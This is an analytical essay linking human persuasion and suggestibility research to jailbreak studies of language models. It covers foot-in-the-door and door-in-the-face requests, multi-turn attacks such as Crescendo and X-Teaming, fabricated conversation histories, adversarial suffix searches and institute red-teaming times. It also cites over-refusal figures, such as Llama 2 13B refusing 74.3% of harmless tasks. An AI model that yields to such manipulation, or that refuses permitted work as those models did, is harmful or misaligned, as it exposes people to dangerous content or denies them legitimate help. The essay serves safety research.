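Meincke and Shapiro also say that a model is more likely to comply if told that a survey of people supports the request, while a survey of AIs has no effect. People look to others like themselves for social proof. If models applied this principle to themselves, the survey of AIs should have been more persuasive, so the result suggests that they learned how people in their training text respond to other people. In the pilot, however, telling GPT-4o mini that 92% rather than 8% of language models had agreed to a similar request raised its compliance on the drug request from 1.0% to 17.5%. Perhaps the effect depends on the model or the phrasing.

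The choice of requests also limits the results. Meincke and colleagues piloted every candidate substance and kept those that the models neither always refused nor always explained. This was sensible, since persuasion can't raise a rate that is already 100%, and a request that a model never answers would reveal little. But it means the 16-point increase applies to borderline requests. GPT-4o never complied in ten of the combinations, which suggests that the same prompts would often fail to change a firm refusal.

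### Starting with a small request

Commitment had by far the largest effect in the 2026 experiment and accounted for about a third of the total increase. The other six principles raised compliance from about 34% to 46%. Commitment was also the only principle that the researchers tested by having the model answer another request first, and psychologists have studied that technique in its own right.

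In the foot-in-the-door technique, someone makes a small request that most people will grant and then a larger one. Freedman and Fraser (1966) named it in *Compliance without Pressure*. In their first experiment, they phoned 156 women in California, asked some of them to answer a few survey questions, and later made a much bigger request. Those who had agreed to the survey were more likely to agree to the bigger request. In the more famous second experiment, fewer than 20% of householders agreed to put up a big safe-driving sign when that was the first request they received, according to Macmillan Learning. Among those who had earlier agreed to display a small sign with a similar message, about three quarters said yes, even though a different person was asking.

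Later experiments mostly found much weaker effects. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, 1984) combined the research and found a correlation of only 0.17 between using the technique and getting agreement, even under the best conditions. The technique worked only for good causes, and its success depended on whether people had received an incentive for the first request.

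The usual explanation is self-perception, in which people who have agreed to help conclude that they are helpful and then act accordingly. If so, a first request that takes more effort should work better, but Dillard and colleagues didn't find this. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, argues that at least six processes are involved, including self-perception, the wish to be consistent, and reactance (resistance to feeling pressured). Reactance makes people less likely to agree, so the technique can help or backfire depending on the situation.

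The foot-in-the-door technique, in which a small request is followed by a larger one, can backfire in a situation that closely resembles a chat with a language model. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, varied who made the second request and when. People who had granted the small request were more likely than a control group to grant the larger one if a different person asked or if two days had passed. They were less likely than the control group to grant it if the same person asked immediately.

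In the 2026 experiment, the same user made both requests without a delay, and the requests about substances did not serve a good cause. On the human evidence, the two-step request should have failed or backfired, yet it had the largest effect of the seven principles. The models showed the human effect without two of the conditions it depends on in people. This counts against the parahuman claim as it applies to the effect's moderators, although the evidence of backfiring comes from a single experiment.

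The control for commitment was the bare request, so the result can't distinguish commitment from a model continuing the conversation's pattern. A further problem, which Jordan (2026) points out in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, is that the answer to the first request was scripted, so the model never decided to give it. A person would have little reason to feel committed to an "agreement" that somebody else had written.

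In Jordan's results for each model, commitment prompts raised the compliance rate from 32.7% to 65.8% in GPT-5 mini and from 26.2% to 86.1% in Gemini 3 Flash, but by only 15.9 points in Haiku 4.5, where commitment ranked fifth of the seven principles. Jordan takes this as a sign that the ranking of techniques differs between models. A simpler explanation for Haiku is that its compliance rate was already high. Since the three models averaged 47% in the control condition, Haiku must have answered the plain request about 82% of the time, so its rate could have risen by 18 points at most.

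### Starting with a large request

The door-in-the-face technique reverses the order. Someone makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then makes a smaller one. In the original experiment, published in 1975, Cialdini and colleagues asked students to work unpaid with young offenders for two years. When the students refused, they were asked to take a group of young offenders to the zoo. Half agreed, compared with 16.7% of students who received only the zoo request.

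Other groups in the experiment showed that people had to refuse the large request, not just hear it, and that the smaller request had to look like a concession from the same person. A direct replication in 2021 found the effect again.

The average effect of the door-in-the-face technique, like that of foot-in-the-door, is much smaller than the effect in the original study. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* gives a correlation of 0.15. In *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy*, Feeley, Anker and Aloe (2012) report a correlation of 0.126 for agreeing to help and 0.052, which is not statistically significant, for actually helping. Feeley's *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) gives 0.14 for agreeing and 0.08 for helping. If about half of all people agree, a correlation of 0.14 means that the technique raises agreement from roughly 43% to 57%.

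Psychologists still disagree about why the door-in-the-face technique works. Cialdini's explanation is that people feel they should return a concession with one of their own. Another is contrast, since an afternoon at the zoo sounds like very little after a request for two years. People may also feel guilty about refusing, or think they should help a good cause. Contrast doesn't easily explain why the effect depends on who makes the second request. If a different person makes it and the first person has left, people are less likely to agree than if they had never refused anything.

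Self-perception theory would predict this reversal, because someone who has just refused to help may conclude that they aren't the helping type. Likewise, if a model continues the text in front of it, it should refuse again once the conversation contains its refusal of a large request.

### Nine models after a refusal

Jordan tested this in August 2026 on nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each of the 60 small requests asked for a single opinion about a type of institution, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its known problems, and none was dangerous. The matching large request asked the model to rank every institution of that type, declare the ranking objectively correct, and say that anyone who disagreed was a fool or brainwashed.

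Every conversation ended with the small request. In the four conditions, it came:

- on its own;
- after the model had refused the matching large request;
- after the model had answered a harmless factual question about the same kind of institution;
- after the model had refused a large request on an unrelated subject.

Each model received each small request ten times per condition. Two AI judges from other companies graded the answers, and an answer counted as compliance only if both agreed. Jordan measured the other conditions again for the comparison in the table's last column, so that column can't be calculated from the rest of the row.

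| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After the larger request | Advantage over an unrelated refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | +21.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | +16.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | +22.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | +14.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | +16.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | +8.2 |
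| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | +5.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | +12.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | +0.7 |

The technique more than doubled Opus 5's compliance rate and cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's to almost zero, although the two models started at similar rates. It significantly raised compliance in four models, significantly lowered it in three, and had no clear effect in GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3 Flash. On 29 of the 60 requests, the technique raised Opus 5's rate and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

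Jordan kept only requests that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four tries, so the set lies near the border of what that model will answer. This selection might exaggerate the gain for Opus 5 compared with a random set of requests, but it doesn't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro fell, because Gemini also had plenty of room to rise. Other companies' models might show gains on requests near their own borders, but nobody has tested this.

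Opus 5 fully refused the large request in only 57.5% of the conversations, and after those refusals it answered the small request 42.3% of the time. When it had already given at least part of the ranking, it answered the small request in nearly every case. Those conversations look more like the foot-in-the-door technique, since the model had already done some of what the user wanted. They inflate the headline figure, but the gain was still between 27 and 34 points when counting only full refusals, depending on how Jordan weighted the requests.

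The harmless question provides part of the control that the commitment prompts lacked. If answering any question on the same subject made a model more willing, compliance should have risen in this condition, but it fell in all nine models, by 3.7 to 34.5 points. GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were in both experiments, and a related answer raised their compliance in Meincke and colleagues' experiment but lowered it in Jordan's. This may be because Meincke and colleagues' first request was of the same kind as the second, so answering it set a direct precedent, whereas answering a factual question about advertising agencies sets no precedent for criticising one. The comparison is loose, though, because the target requests were very different. Harmless questions also had little effect when Jordan used requests from public benchmarks.

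### A refusal and its scope

The most human-like finding, in the last column, is that models always complied more after refusing the matching large request than after refusing an unrelated one. The difference was significant in seven models but tiny in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which almost never complied after either refusal. Jordan calls this difference a concession premium and compares it with the human finding that the second request must be a concession.

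Another possible explanation is that the accusation has already appeared in the conversation by the time the small request arrives, because the matching large request contains the same accusation about the same institutions. The unrelated request and the harmless question both lack it. Jordan could test this by adding a condition in which the user makes the small request, gets a refusal, and makes it again. The accusation would then appear twice without any concession.

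The models differ in how they react to having refused anything at all. After refusing an unrelated large request, Opus 5 became 16.8 points more likely to answer the small one, and Opus 4.5 became 10.7 points more likely. This looks like a contrast effect, since a mild request may seem reasonable after an outrageous one. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 showed no clear change, and the other five models became 11.8 to 30.5 points less likely to answer. Haiku 4.5's drop was so large that the concession offset only part of it.

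Jordan proposes that models stick to the policy stated in their own refusals. In nearly all of the refusals of the small requests that Jordan examined, the model's objection was that it didn't know the answer and would be guessing. A user who then asks for one opinion instead of an objective ranking removes that objection, so the model can answer without contradicting itself. But if the model has refused to write something harmful, a shorter version is still covered by that refusal.

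Results from public benchmarks fit this account. Jordan took requests that six of the models sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and wrote a larger version of each. Asking for the larger version first did not make any model answer significantly more often. Opus 5's answer rate, which had risen 36.5 points on the opinion requests, fell 13.3 points on these, although with only 30 requests the drop could be due to chance. Most of the benchmark refusals were of requests for something the user could use, such as instructions, code or a message to send.

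Jordan then rewrote 265 of these requests to ask for an explanation of the same topic, and the models consistently answered 263 of them. This shows how much the models' willingness to answer depends on what the user asks for, but it is not successful persuasion, because the user no longer gets the instructions. Jordan didn't include a control that reworded the requests while still asking for something usable, so some of the change could come from the rewording itself, though it is hard to believe that this would account for nearly all of it.

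The door-in-the-face technique therefore looks like a poor way to obtain dangerous instructions. Jordan did not test it on the most harmful requests, but its only significant effects on the benchmark requests were negative. The foot-in-the-door technique is the greater concern, and attackers already use longer versions of it.

The models on which the technique backfired don't seem to have recognised a trick. None of the 5,400 replies in the door-in-the-face condition mentioned a persuasion tactic. A model could notice a tactic without mentioning it, but the replies give no evidence that these models resisted because they noticed one, as people do.

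### Comparing the sizes

Psychologists report the human effects as correlations, so the model results need converting. For two groups of equal size with compliance rates $p_1$ (with the technique) and $p_0$ (without it), the correlation is

$$r = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{2\sqrt{\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average of the two rates.

| Technique and sample | Compliance rate without → with | Correlation |
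|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-door, average of human studies up to 1984 | – | 0.17 |
| Foot-in-the-door (commitment), three models | 47% → 83% | 0.38 |
| Door-in-the-face, original human experiment | 16.7% → 50.0% | 0.35 |
| Door-in-the-face, average of human studies up to 2025 | – | 0.14 for saying yes, 0.08 for doing it |
| Door-in-the-face, Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% → 65.8% | 0.37 |
| Door-in-the-face, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% → 1.7% | −0.34 |
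| Door-in-the-face, average of nine models | 25.9% → 30.5% | 0.05 |

The effects in individual models are two or more times as large as the human averages, but this comparison exaggerates the difference. A human average covers many experiments with different wordings, causes and populations, including some in which the technique worked poorly. Each model figure comes from a single experiment, with requests that the researchers chose because the model might either agree or refuse. The original door-in-the-face experiment found an effect as large as Opus 5's, but later research found one less than half as large. The model effects may well shrink too as researchers try more requests.

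The nine models' average effect, 0.05, is close to the human figure for actually helping, but only by coincidence. It combines large effects in opposite directions and would change completely with a different selection of models, so it is not evidence that models respond to the technique much as people do.

The human finding does not reliably predict whether the technique will help or backfire on an untested model. It predicted the direction correctly for five of the nine models, about as often as a coin toss would. The developer and the model's strength aren't reliable predictors either. Haiku 4.5 reacted differently from Anthropic's larger models. The technique helped less on Opus 4.8 than on the older Opus 4.5, and it backfired on the strongest OpenAI and Google models in the experiment. Eight of the nine models were services that their developers can update without changing the name,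 so these results describe the models only as they were in August 2026.

People may differ just as much. A small average effect could result from some people feeling obliged to agree after refusing and others feeling annoyed. Researchers can't easily check this, because a person catches on after one or two attempts, whereas Jordan could start 600 new conversations with the same model. If each model resembles one individual more than a population, the reversal is less surprising. But it matters more in practice than one person's quirk would, because the model repeats it in conversations with every user.

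The effects of the two techniques also seem to differ more in models than in people. In people, their average effects are almost the same, at 0.17 and 0.15 in Dillard and colleagues' review. In the three models that both research teams tested, starting with a small request raised compliance by 16 to 60 points, while starting with a large one changed it by −16, −2 and +5. This is roughly what we would expect if the models were continuing the conversation's pattern of answers or refusals. Opus 5 doesn't fit this explanation, because it became more willing after a refusal, but Meincke and colleagues didn't test it. The two experiments also used very different requests, so a fair comparison would need to try both techniques on the same ones.

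## Attacks spread over many turns, and attacks no person faces

In a multi-turn attack, someone spreads a jailbreak attempt over several messages, usually starting with something harmless and moving towards the forbidden request. Weng, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Foot-In-The-Door*, based an attack on the finding that people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. Across seven models, it succeeded on average on 94% of one set of harmful requests and 91% of another. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% over five turns, compared with 35% in one, and suggests that long conversations weaken a model's defences.

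That description would also suit a long police interrogation, and it is natural to imagine a user wearing down a chatbot in the same way. But there are at least four reasons why a longer attack might succeed more often:

1. Pressure accumulates, so each message is harder to refuse than the last.
2. The model has already given answers that lean towards the request, and it stays consistent with them.
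3. The attacker spreads the harmful intent so thinly that the model doesn't recognise it.
4. More messages give the attacker more tries.

Three tests help to tell these apart.

| Explanation | Send only the last message, in a new conversation | Replace the model's earlier answers with neutral text | Give single-message attacks as many tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated pressure | Success falls | Little change | The long conversation still does better |
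| Consistency with earlier answers | Success falls | Success falls | The long conversation still does better |
| Unrecognised intent | Success falls | Little change | The long conversation still does better |
| More tries | No change | No change | The advantage disappears |

Explanations based on accumulated pressure and on unrecognised intent predict the same results here. To tell them apart, researchers have to find out whether the model recognises the harm, because pressure can only weaken a refusal if the model recognises a reason to refuse.

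### The arithmetic of repeated tries

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

An attack that works 5% of the time has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, even though the model is as likely to resist the last attempt as the first.

Wearing a model down would mean that the chance itself rises because of what came before. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) measures this with the hazard, which is the chance that the next try succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed. If the hazard at try *i* is $h_i$, then

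$$P = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k}(1 - h_i)$$

If the hazard started at 5% and rose by one percentage point per try, 20 tries would succeed about 96% of the time. But total success rises with the number of tries even if the hazard doesn't, so a rising total isn't evidence of erosion. For example, *AutoAdv* reports 86% success over five turns, slightly less than the 88% expected from five independent tries at 35% each.

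This doesn't rule out erosion, because the formula overestimates success when some requests are harder than others. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time on half of the requests and never on the rest. The average is still 5%, but 20 tries succeed on only 44% of requests. Real attacks show the same kind of shortfall. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, reran several collections of scripted conversations against the same models. One older collection succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B 6.3% of the time in a single run, 16.9% within five runs and 23.8% within ten. The formula predicts 27.8% within five runs and 47.8% within ten. Five real tries at an average of 35% would probably also achieve less than 88%, so the conversation may have helped *AutoAdv* somewhat.

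The most direct way to compare single-message and multi-turn attacks fairly is to give them similar resources. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained one AI agent to get another to break its rules, either in a single message or over up to three turns. Peak success was 73.1% with one message and 77.4% with several, and the single-message attacker was allowed more text. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) found that the better approach depended on the task and the model. Neither result suggests that several turns give an attacker a large, reliable advantage, although three turns may be too few for pressure to build.

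### Budgets and judges

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five published multi-turn attacks on the same 159 harmful behaviours. They first used each attack's original settings, with up to 50 exchanges, and its own automated judge of success. They then required three judges to agree, and finally also limited every attack to ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. The table gives the success rates against GPT-5.

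| Attack | Own budget, own judge | Own budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

The attack that looked weakest at first finished second. Foot-In-The-Door fell from second to last, mostly because of stricter judging. On the other three models tested, it succeeded between 17.6% and 28.9% of the time under the strictest conditions. The 94% success rate that Weng and colleagues reported therefore seems to depend heavily on what a judge will accept, though they also used different requests, mostly different models, and three attempts per request.

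The number of tries matters more for some attacks than for others. With each attack's own judge, the smaller budget lowered success rates against GPT-5 by 35.2 points for Chain of Attack and 24.8 for X-Teaming, but made almost no difference to Crescendo, which escalates gradually and adapts each message to the model's last reply. In another test, Zhang and colleagues ran Crescendo's single fixed strategy repeatedly, with some randomness in the wording, and compared it with X-Teaming's pool of deliberately different strategies. After enough runs, the two did about equally well, so retrying with random variation can achieve as much as planning different strategies. The quality of the messages still mattered, since success fell substantially when another attack's way of writing them replaced Crescendo's.

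In *MultiBreak*, multi-turn conversations succeeded more often than single messages with the same harmful aims, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In one category where single messages did badly, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by 44.8 points. This has been read as showing that the turns themselves make the difference, but the two groups of attacks also differed in how they were written and selected. A different program wrote the single messages, and Song and colleagues kept new multi-turn conversations only if they had already worked on a panel of models. The single messages were not filtered this way. Measured success also depended on the judge. For one small DeepSeek model, one judge counted 83.3% of the multi-turn attacks as successful and another counted 26.6%.

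### Does the conversation weaken the model?

An attack's success rate at each point in a conversation is more informative than the total. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open models, with a copy of each playing a user who kept pursuing one harmful aim, either medical or about weapons. Each long conversation ran to 51 replies. Depending on the model and the aim, 85–100% of first replies were safe, but only 38–61% of sixth replies and 15–44% of last replies were. Because these are shares of the replies at each point, extra tries alone would not have lowered them, so something in the conversations made unsafe replies more likely.

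Pressure may not have caused the fall in safe replies. The conversations continued after the first unsafe reply, and a model that has given in once may keep giving unsafe replies. If a model never recovered after giving in, a constant 4% chance of giving in at each reply would leave only about 12% of replies safe by the end. The timing doesn't suggest growing pressure either. Averaged over the six combinations of model and aim, the share of safe replies fell by 47 percentage points over the first six replies and by only 19 over the next 45. Salmani and Lewis say that their design can't separate the effects of repetition, conversation length and the model's own earlier answers. They could learn more from the same data by counting, at each turn, only the conversations in which the model had not yet given in.

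*TAF-MED* (2026) reports figures of roughly this kind for 4,000 three-message conversations in which users said they intended to treat themselves. Unsafe medical guidance appeared in 26.4% of replies to the first message, 63.0% to the second and 53.1% to the third. Of the conversations that were safe after the first message, 61.4% later became unsafe. That is an average hazard, or chance that a still-safe conversation becomes unsafe, of about 38% for each of the last two messages. If each conversation's chance of an unsafe reply had stayed fixed, the hazard should have been no higher than 26%, because the conversations most prone to unsafe replies would tend to have dropped out after the first message.

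So the hazard did rise, which more tries alone can't explain. But the later messages also differed in content from the first, and that may have caused the rise. The fall at the third message is another reason to doubt that pressure was steadily building. Depending on the model, between 24.4% and 96.2% of initially safe conversations turned unsafe.

### Resetting the conversation and editing the past

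Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, ran a test similar to the reset test. They took successful attacks, deleted the earliest user messages and replayed the rest in a new conversation, where the model wrote fresh replies. For 111 successful five-turn attacks, the shortest remaining sequence that got as far as the original contained 51% of the messages on average. More than half of the successful two-turn attacks worked with the last message alone.

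This result is mixed for every explanation. Many attacks needed some of the conversation, so they weren't just independent tries at a single message. But much of the supposed build-up was unnecessary. The 51% may be too high or too low, because the model can respond differently on each replay. Testing several lengths and keeping the shortest that works will sometimes select one that worked only by chance.

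A second experiment is harder to explain by accumulated pressure. Wei and colleagues gave failed X-Teaming attacks five more turns. Continuing the full conversation raised success by 8.8 points on average across six models. Going back to the most promising point and keeping everything before it raised success by 10.5 points, while keeping only a shortened history raised it by 17.4. If pressure accumulated, shortening the history should have made the attacks less successful. Finding the shorter history required extra runs against the model, so part of this gain may come from more tries.

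Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, tested the effect of conversation history using an attack that sets up a role for the model and then continues in that role. Against Llama 3 8B, the full attack succeeded on 94% of requests. Removing the history, so that the attacker only made repeated separate requests, lowered success by 25.5 points, more than any other change did, but the attack still succeeded on about two thirds of requests.

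The same researchers then kept the final request fixed and edited the conversation before it. Shuffling the earlier exchanges made the model less likely to comply, and so did inserting a refusal, especially late in the conversation. This supports the explanation that the model tries to stay consistent with its earlier answers. A suspect worn down by interrogation may deny the crime dozens of times before confessing, whereas a single refusal made the model more likely to refuse again.

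The model's internal activity also changed mostly at the start. The signal associated with refusal fell from 2.35 for the plain request to 0.13 after the first turn of the attack, and then declined only slightly. The opening role seems to have caused most of the drop, so the result doesn't resemble a person giving in from exhaustion during a long interview.

Inserting a refusal shows that a model's past answers can affect its later ones, but not how much its real answers usually do. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) took 2,973 conversations about ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding and replaced all of the model's earlier answers with the word "Acknowledged", leaving the user's messages unchanged. Scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In selected conversations that had gone badly, replacing just one answer often helped, although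 most replacements changed nothing. Making the same edit to successful jailbreaks would directly test whether a model's earlier concessions make it more likely to give in again.

### Whether the model notices

The third explanation depends on the model failing to recognise where a conversation is heading. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) supports it. During Crescendo attacks, a model's activations resembled those for harmless text, even when it was producing what the attacker wanted.

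Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In three small open models, they found that harmful conversations became easier to tell apart from harmless ones as they went on, and were easiest to tell apart when the model's context included the whole conversation. They conclude that these attacks don't work by suppressing the model's representation of harm.

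Part of the conflict arises because the earlier work examined the model's answers, using five hand-made attacks on one model, while Husieva and Alvarez examined the end of the user's message. Their result could also arise because later messages tend to state the harmful aim more openly. They got their clearest signal by comparing multi-turn conversations, so the information about harm may be present in a form that training on single requests never connected to refusing. In that case the model's activations would contain information about the harm, but the attack would still get past its safety training, much as the unrecognised-intent explanation predicts.

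*TROJail* (2025) found that openly harmful messages in the middle of a conversation tend to trigger a refusal and spoil the attack. This also suggests that pressure doesn't wear models down, because if it did, pushing harder should usually have helped.

I think accumulated pressure has the least support of the four explanations. Repeated tries and lenient judges inflate many of the headline success rates. The conversation itself also contributes, but its effects look more like a model following the pattern of its context, or missing the significance of a gradual approach, than like fatigue. Nobody has yet run all three tests on the same attack, so we don't know how much each factor contributes.

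### How the newest models fare

Recent models resist these attacks better than older ones, but no official tester describes one that can't be broken. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. The time this took for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a similar increase, roughly 40-fold, in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different requests.

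Protection also depended on the subject. Davies gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Model capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), and Davies attributes the improvement to developers' work on safeguards. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the same team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

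The six hours of testing measure how long experts take to find an attack that works, and the experts can start a fresh conversation whenever they like. The hours in research on false confessions are different, because a long interrogation acts on one tired person who remembers all of it.

Developers publish their own results in the system cards that accompany new models. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor in multi-turn tests. So a change in how a model handles single messages doesn't necessarily carry over to conversations. The card also reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 had safety results comparable to those of Opus 4.8, with high rates of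 harmless replies to single harmful requests.

The October 2026 experiment by Wei and colleagues provides useful outside figures on recent models because it tested old and new models with the same attack, X-Teaming. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on 159 harmful behaviours.

| Model | After five turns | After five more turns in the same conversation | After five more turns from a shortened history |
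|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 90.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 54.7% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 23.9% | 34.0% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 22.0% | 33.9% |

GPT-5.6 Luna resisted far better than the older Llama model, but a more persistent attacker still succeeded on a third of the behaviours. None of these models is its developer's strongest, and the figures come from automated judging, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating real risk.

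### Attacks with no human counterpart

A model normally starts each new conversation with no record of the last, so only the attacker can learn from failed attempts. Human studies of repeated questioning can't predict what happens in this case, because the people in those studies are affected by earlier rounds of questioning.

Attackers can also run thousands of attempts at once. The Star describes how testers at the British institute, after a model refused a request, used a program to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe for a lethal mixture. At that scale, very rare failures matter. Suppose one model gives in to 0.1% of attempts and another to 0.001%. Both would look completely firm on a test with 15 leading questions. But in 3,000 independent attempts, an attacker would succeed at least once against the first model about 95% of the time and against the second about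 3%. Suggestibility scales measure how a person typically responds and aren't precise enough to detect a difference this small. A fraudster who phones thousands of people also benefits from large numbers, but is looking for the most gullible person rather than a rare lapse by one person.

**Invented past answers.** Someone who controls the conversation's record can insert answers the model never gave, as researchers did with button presses in the shock experiment. Suspects can compare an interrogator's lie about what they said earlier with their own memory, but a model's only memory of the conversation is the record.

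Weng and colleagues took conversations in which one model had gradually given in and presented them to other models as those models' own. In the results they describe, the attacks succeeded 64–85% of the time. The effect of a false history isn't always large. When *GRAF* (2025) added fabricated answers to an existing attack, success changed by between −2 and +14 points across six models, with 50 requests each. As with the scripted first answers in the two-step requests, the model didn't choose the earlier answers, so theories of commitment don't predict an effect. But a model that continues the text it is given would respond to a false history much as it does to a true one.

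A search program can adjust a string of characters until adding it to a harmful request makes a model more likely to comply. The string often looks like nonsense to a person. In a comparison by Li, Zhang and colleagues, the best-known method of this kind succeeded on 34.5% of requests against Llama 3 8B, 12.5% against GPT-4o and 3.0% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most conversational attacks succeeded more often against the same models, all of which are now old. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute introduced a newer automated search technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

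Suggestibility is the acceptance of a message, and a meaningless string contains no message, whether flattery, a claim of authority or a challenge to an answer. We can't use the conditions that make people yield, such as uncertainty or trust in the questioner, to predict which string will work or on which model. A model could resist every leading question and still fail against one of these strings.

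## What helps people and models resist

If models give in for the same reasons as people, whatever helps people resist should help models too. But resistance is only useful if it is selective. A model that refused every request and never changed an answer couldn't be jailbroken, but it would also refuse harmless requests and reject valid corrections. When judging a protective measure, these errors matter as much as the pressure it helps a model resist.

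### Warnings

Psychologists have mostly tested warnings against the misinformation effect, in which a misleading account alters what witnesses later report. *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) combined 25 studies in which the warning came after the misleading account. On average, the warning cut the effect to less than half its usual size. The results varied widely, and the effect disappeared in some experiments but stayed strong in others (Higham et al., 2017).

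People who are warned beforehand can look out for false details as they arrive. Tufts Now's *Warning Witnesses of the Possibility of Misinformation Helps Protect Their Memory Accuracy* (2020) reports that early warnings reduced errors even when researchers tested people's memory repeatedly. Many kinds of warning work, including saying that an account may contain errors and discrediting its source. According to *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, revealing the experiment's real purpose is especially effective.

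*Sensitization instructions can reduce the misinformation effect* (2024) provides some evidence that warnings don't work simply by making people doubt everything. People who received the instructions were less misled, and their confidence was also a better guide to whether they were right.

For a model, the equivalent of a warning is a caution in the system message or the user's prompt. The explicit prohibitions in Köbis and colleagues' cheating task were similar and only partly effective. Warnings may help models less than people because they work by prompting the reader to notice a mismatch, and models often miss false premises even when asked about them directly. Methods that catch more false premises also tend to reject more true ones. Many harmful requests also contain no false detail to notice.

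### "No", "I don't know" and an explanation

On the second version of the Gudjonsson scale, which uses the bicycle accident story, researchers also record how people avoid a suggestion. They may answer "no" or "I don't know", or explain what is wrong with the question, for example that the story never mentioned what it asks about. The table shows results for the first round of questions. The first two columns of figures come from Gudjonsson and colleagues' study of 454 children, and the last two from their dyslexia study of 204.

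| Response | Average use (15 questions) | Correlation with compliance score | Correlation with spotting absurdities | Correlation with suggested details recalled a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 1.9 | −0.33 | 0.39 | −0.20 |
| "No" | 4.7 | −0.22 | 0.07 | −0.13 |
| "I don't know" | 0.9 | −0.15 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Only the explanations were clearly related to noticing that something was wrong. Gudjonsson and colleagues call "I don't know" the weakest form of resistance because a child can say it without detecting the false detail. They suspect that it leaves people open to absorbing the detail later. The correlation of 0.03 supports neither that suspicion nor a protective effect, but children gave this answer less than once on average, which left little variation to study.

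When the model in Tran's experiment was allowed to abstain, it declined most of the questions it had been answering correctly. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found a similar problem in older open models that had to judge whether texts were offensive. When the prompt didn't force an answer, Llama 2 13B refused 74.3% of these harmless tasks and Gemma 2 9B refused 39.7%. Prompt wording made little difference when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. These models therefore seem to have declined because a subject sounded sensitive, whereas a witness should say "I don't know" when unsure.

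Explanations seem to work better than stock refusals for models as well. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained only on reasons for refusing wrongly refused fewer harmless requests than models trained on a stock refusal followed by those reasons. In a further experiment with five alarming words, such as "kill" and "steal", including the stock refusal made models less willing to answer requests containing the word being tested.

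This resembles the result in children, but the cause is different. A child's explanation is a sign that the child has noticed the mismatch. Training a model on explanations removes a repeated phrase that the model would otherwise learn to associate with alarming words.

### Commitment and reasoning

Writing down an answer first greatly reduced conformity in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment. Commitment is less clearly useful against false memories. Horry et al. (2020) reviewed research on the Self-Administered Interview, a form on which witnesses record what they remember. The form could protect memory from later distortion, but people who use it typically report more incorrect details as well as more correct ones. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* found that testing people's memory after the event didn't significantly change the misinformation effect.

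Huang and Zhang's results with planted rationales suggest that having stated its reasons does little to help a model resist pressure. Keeping a model's earlier comments in the conversation did reduce obedience in the shock experiment, although repetition may explain part of that effect.

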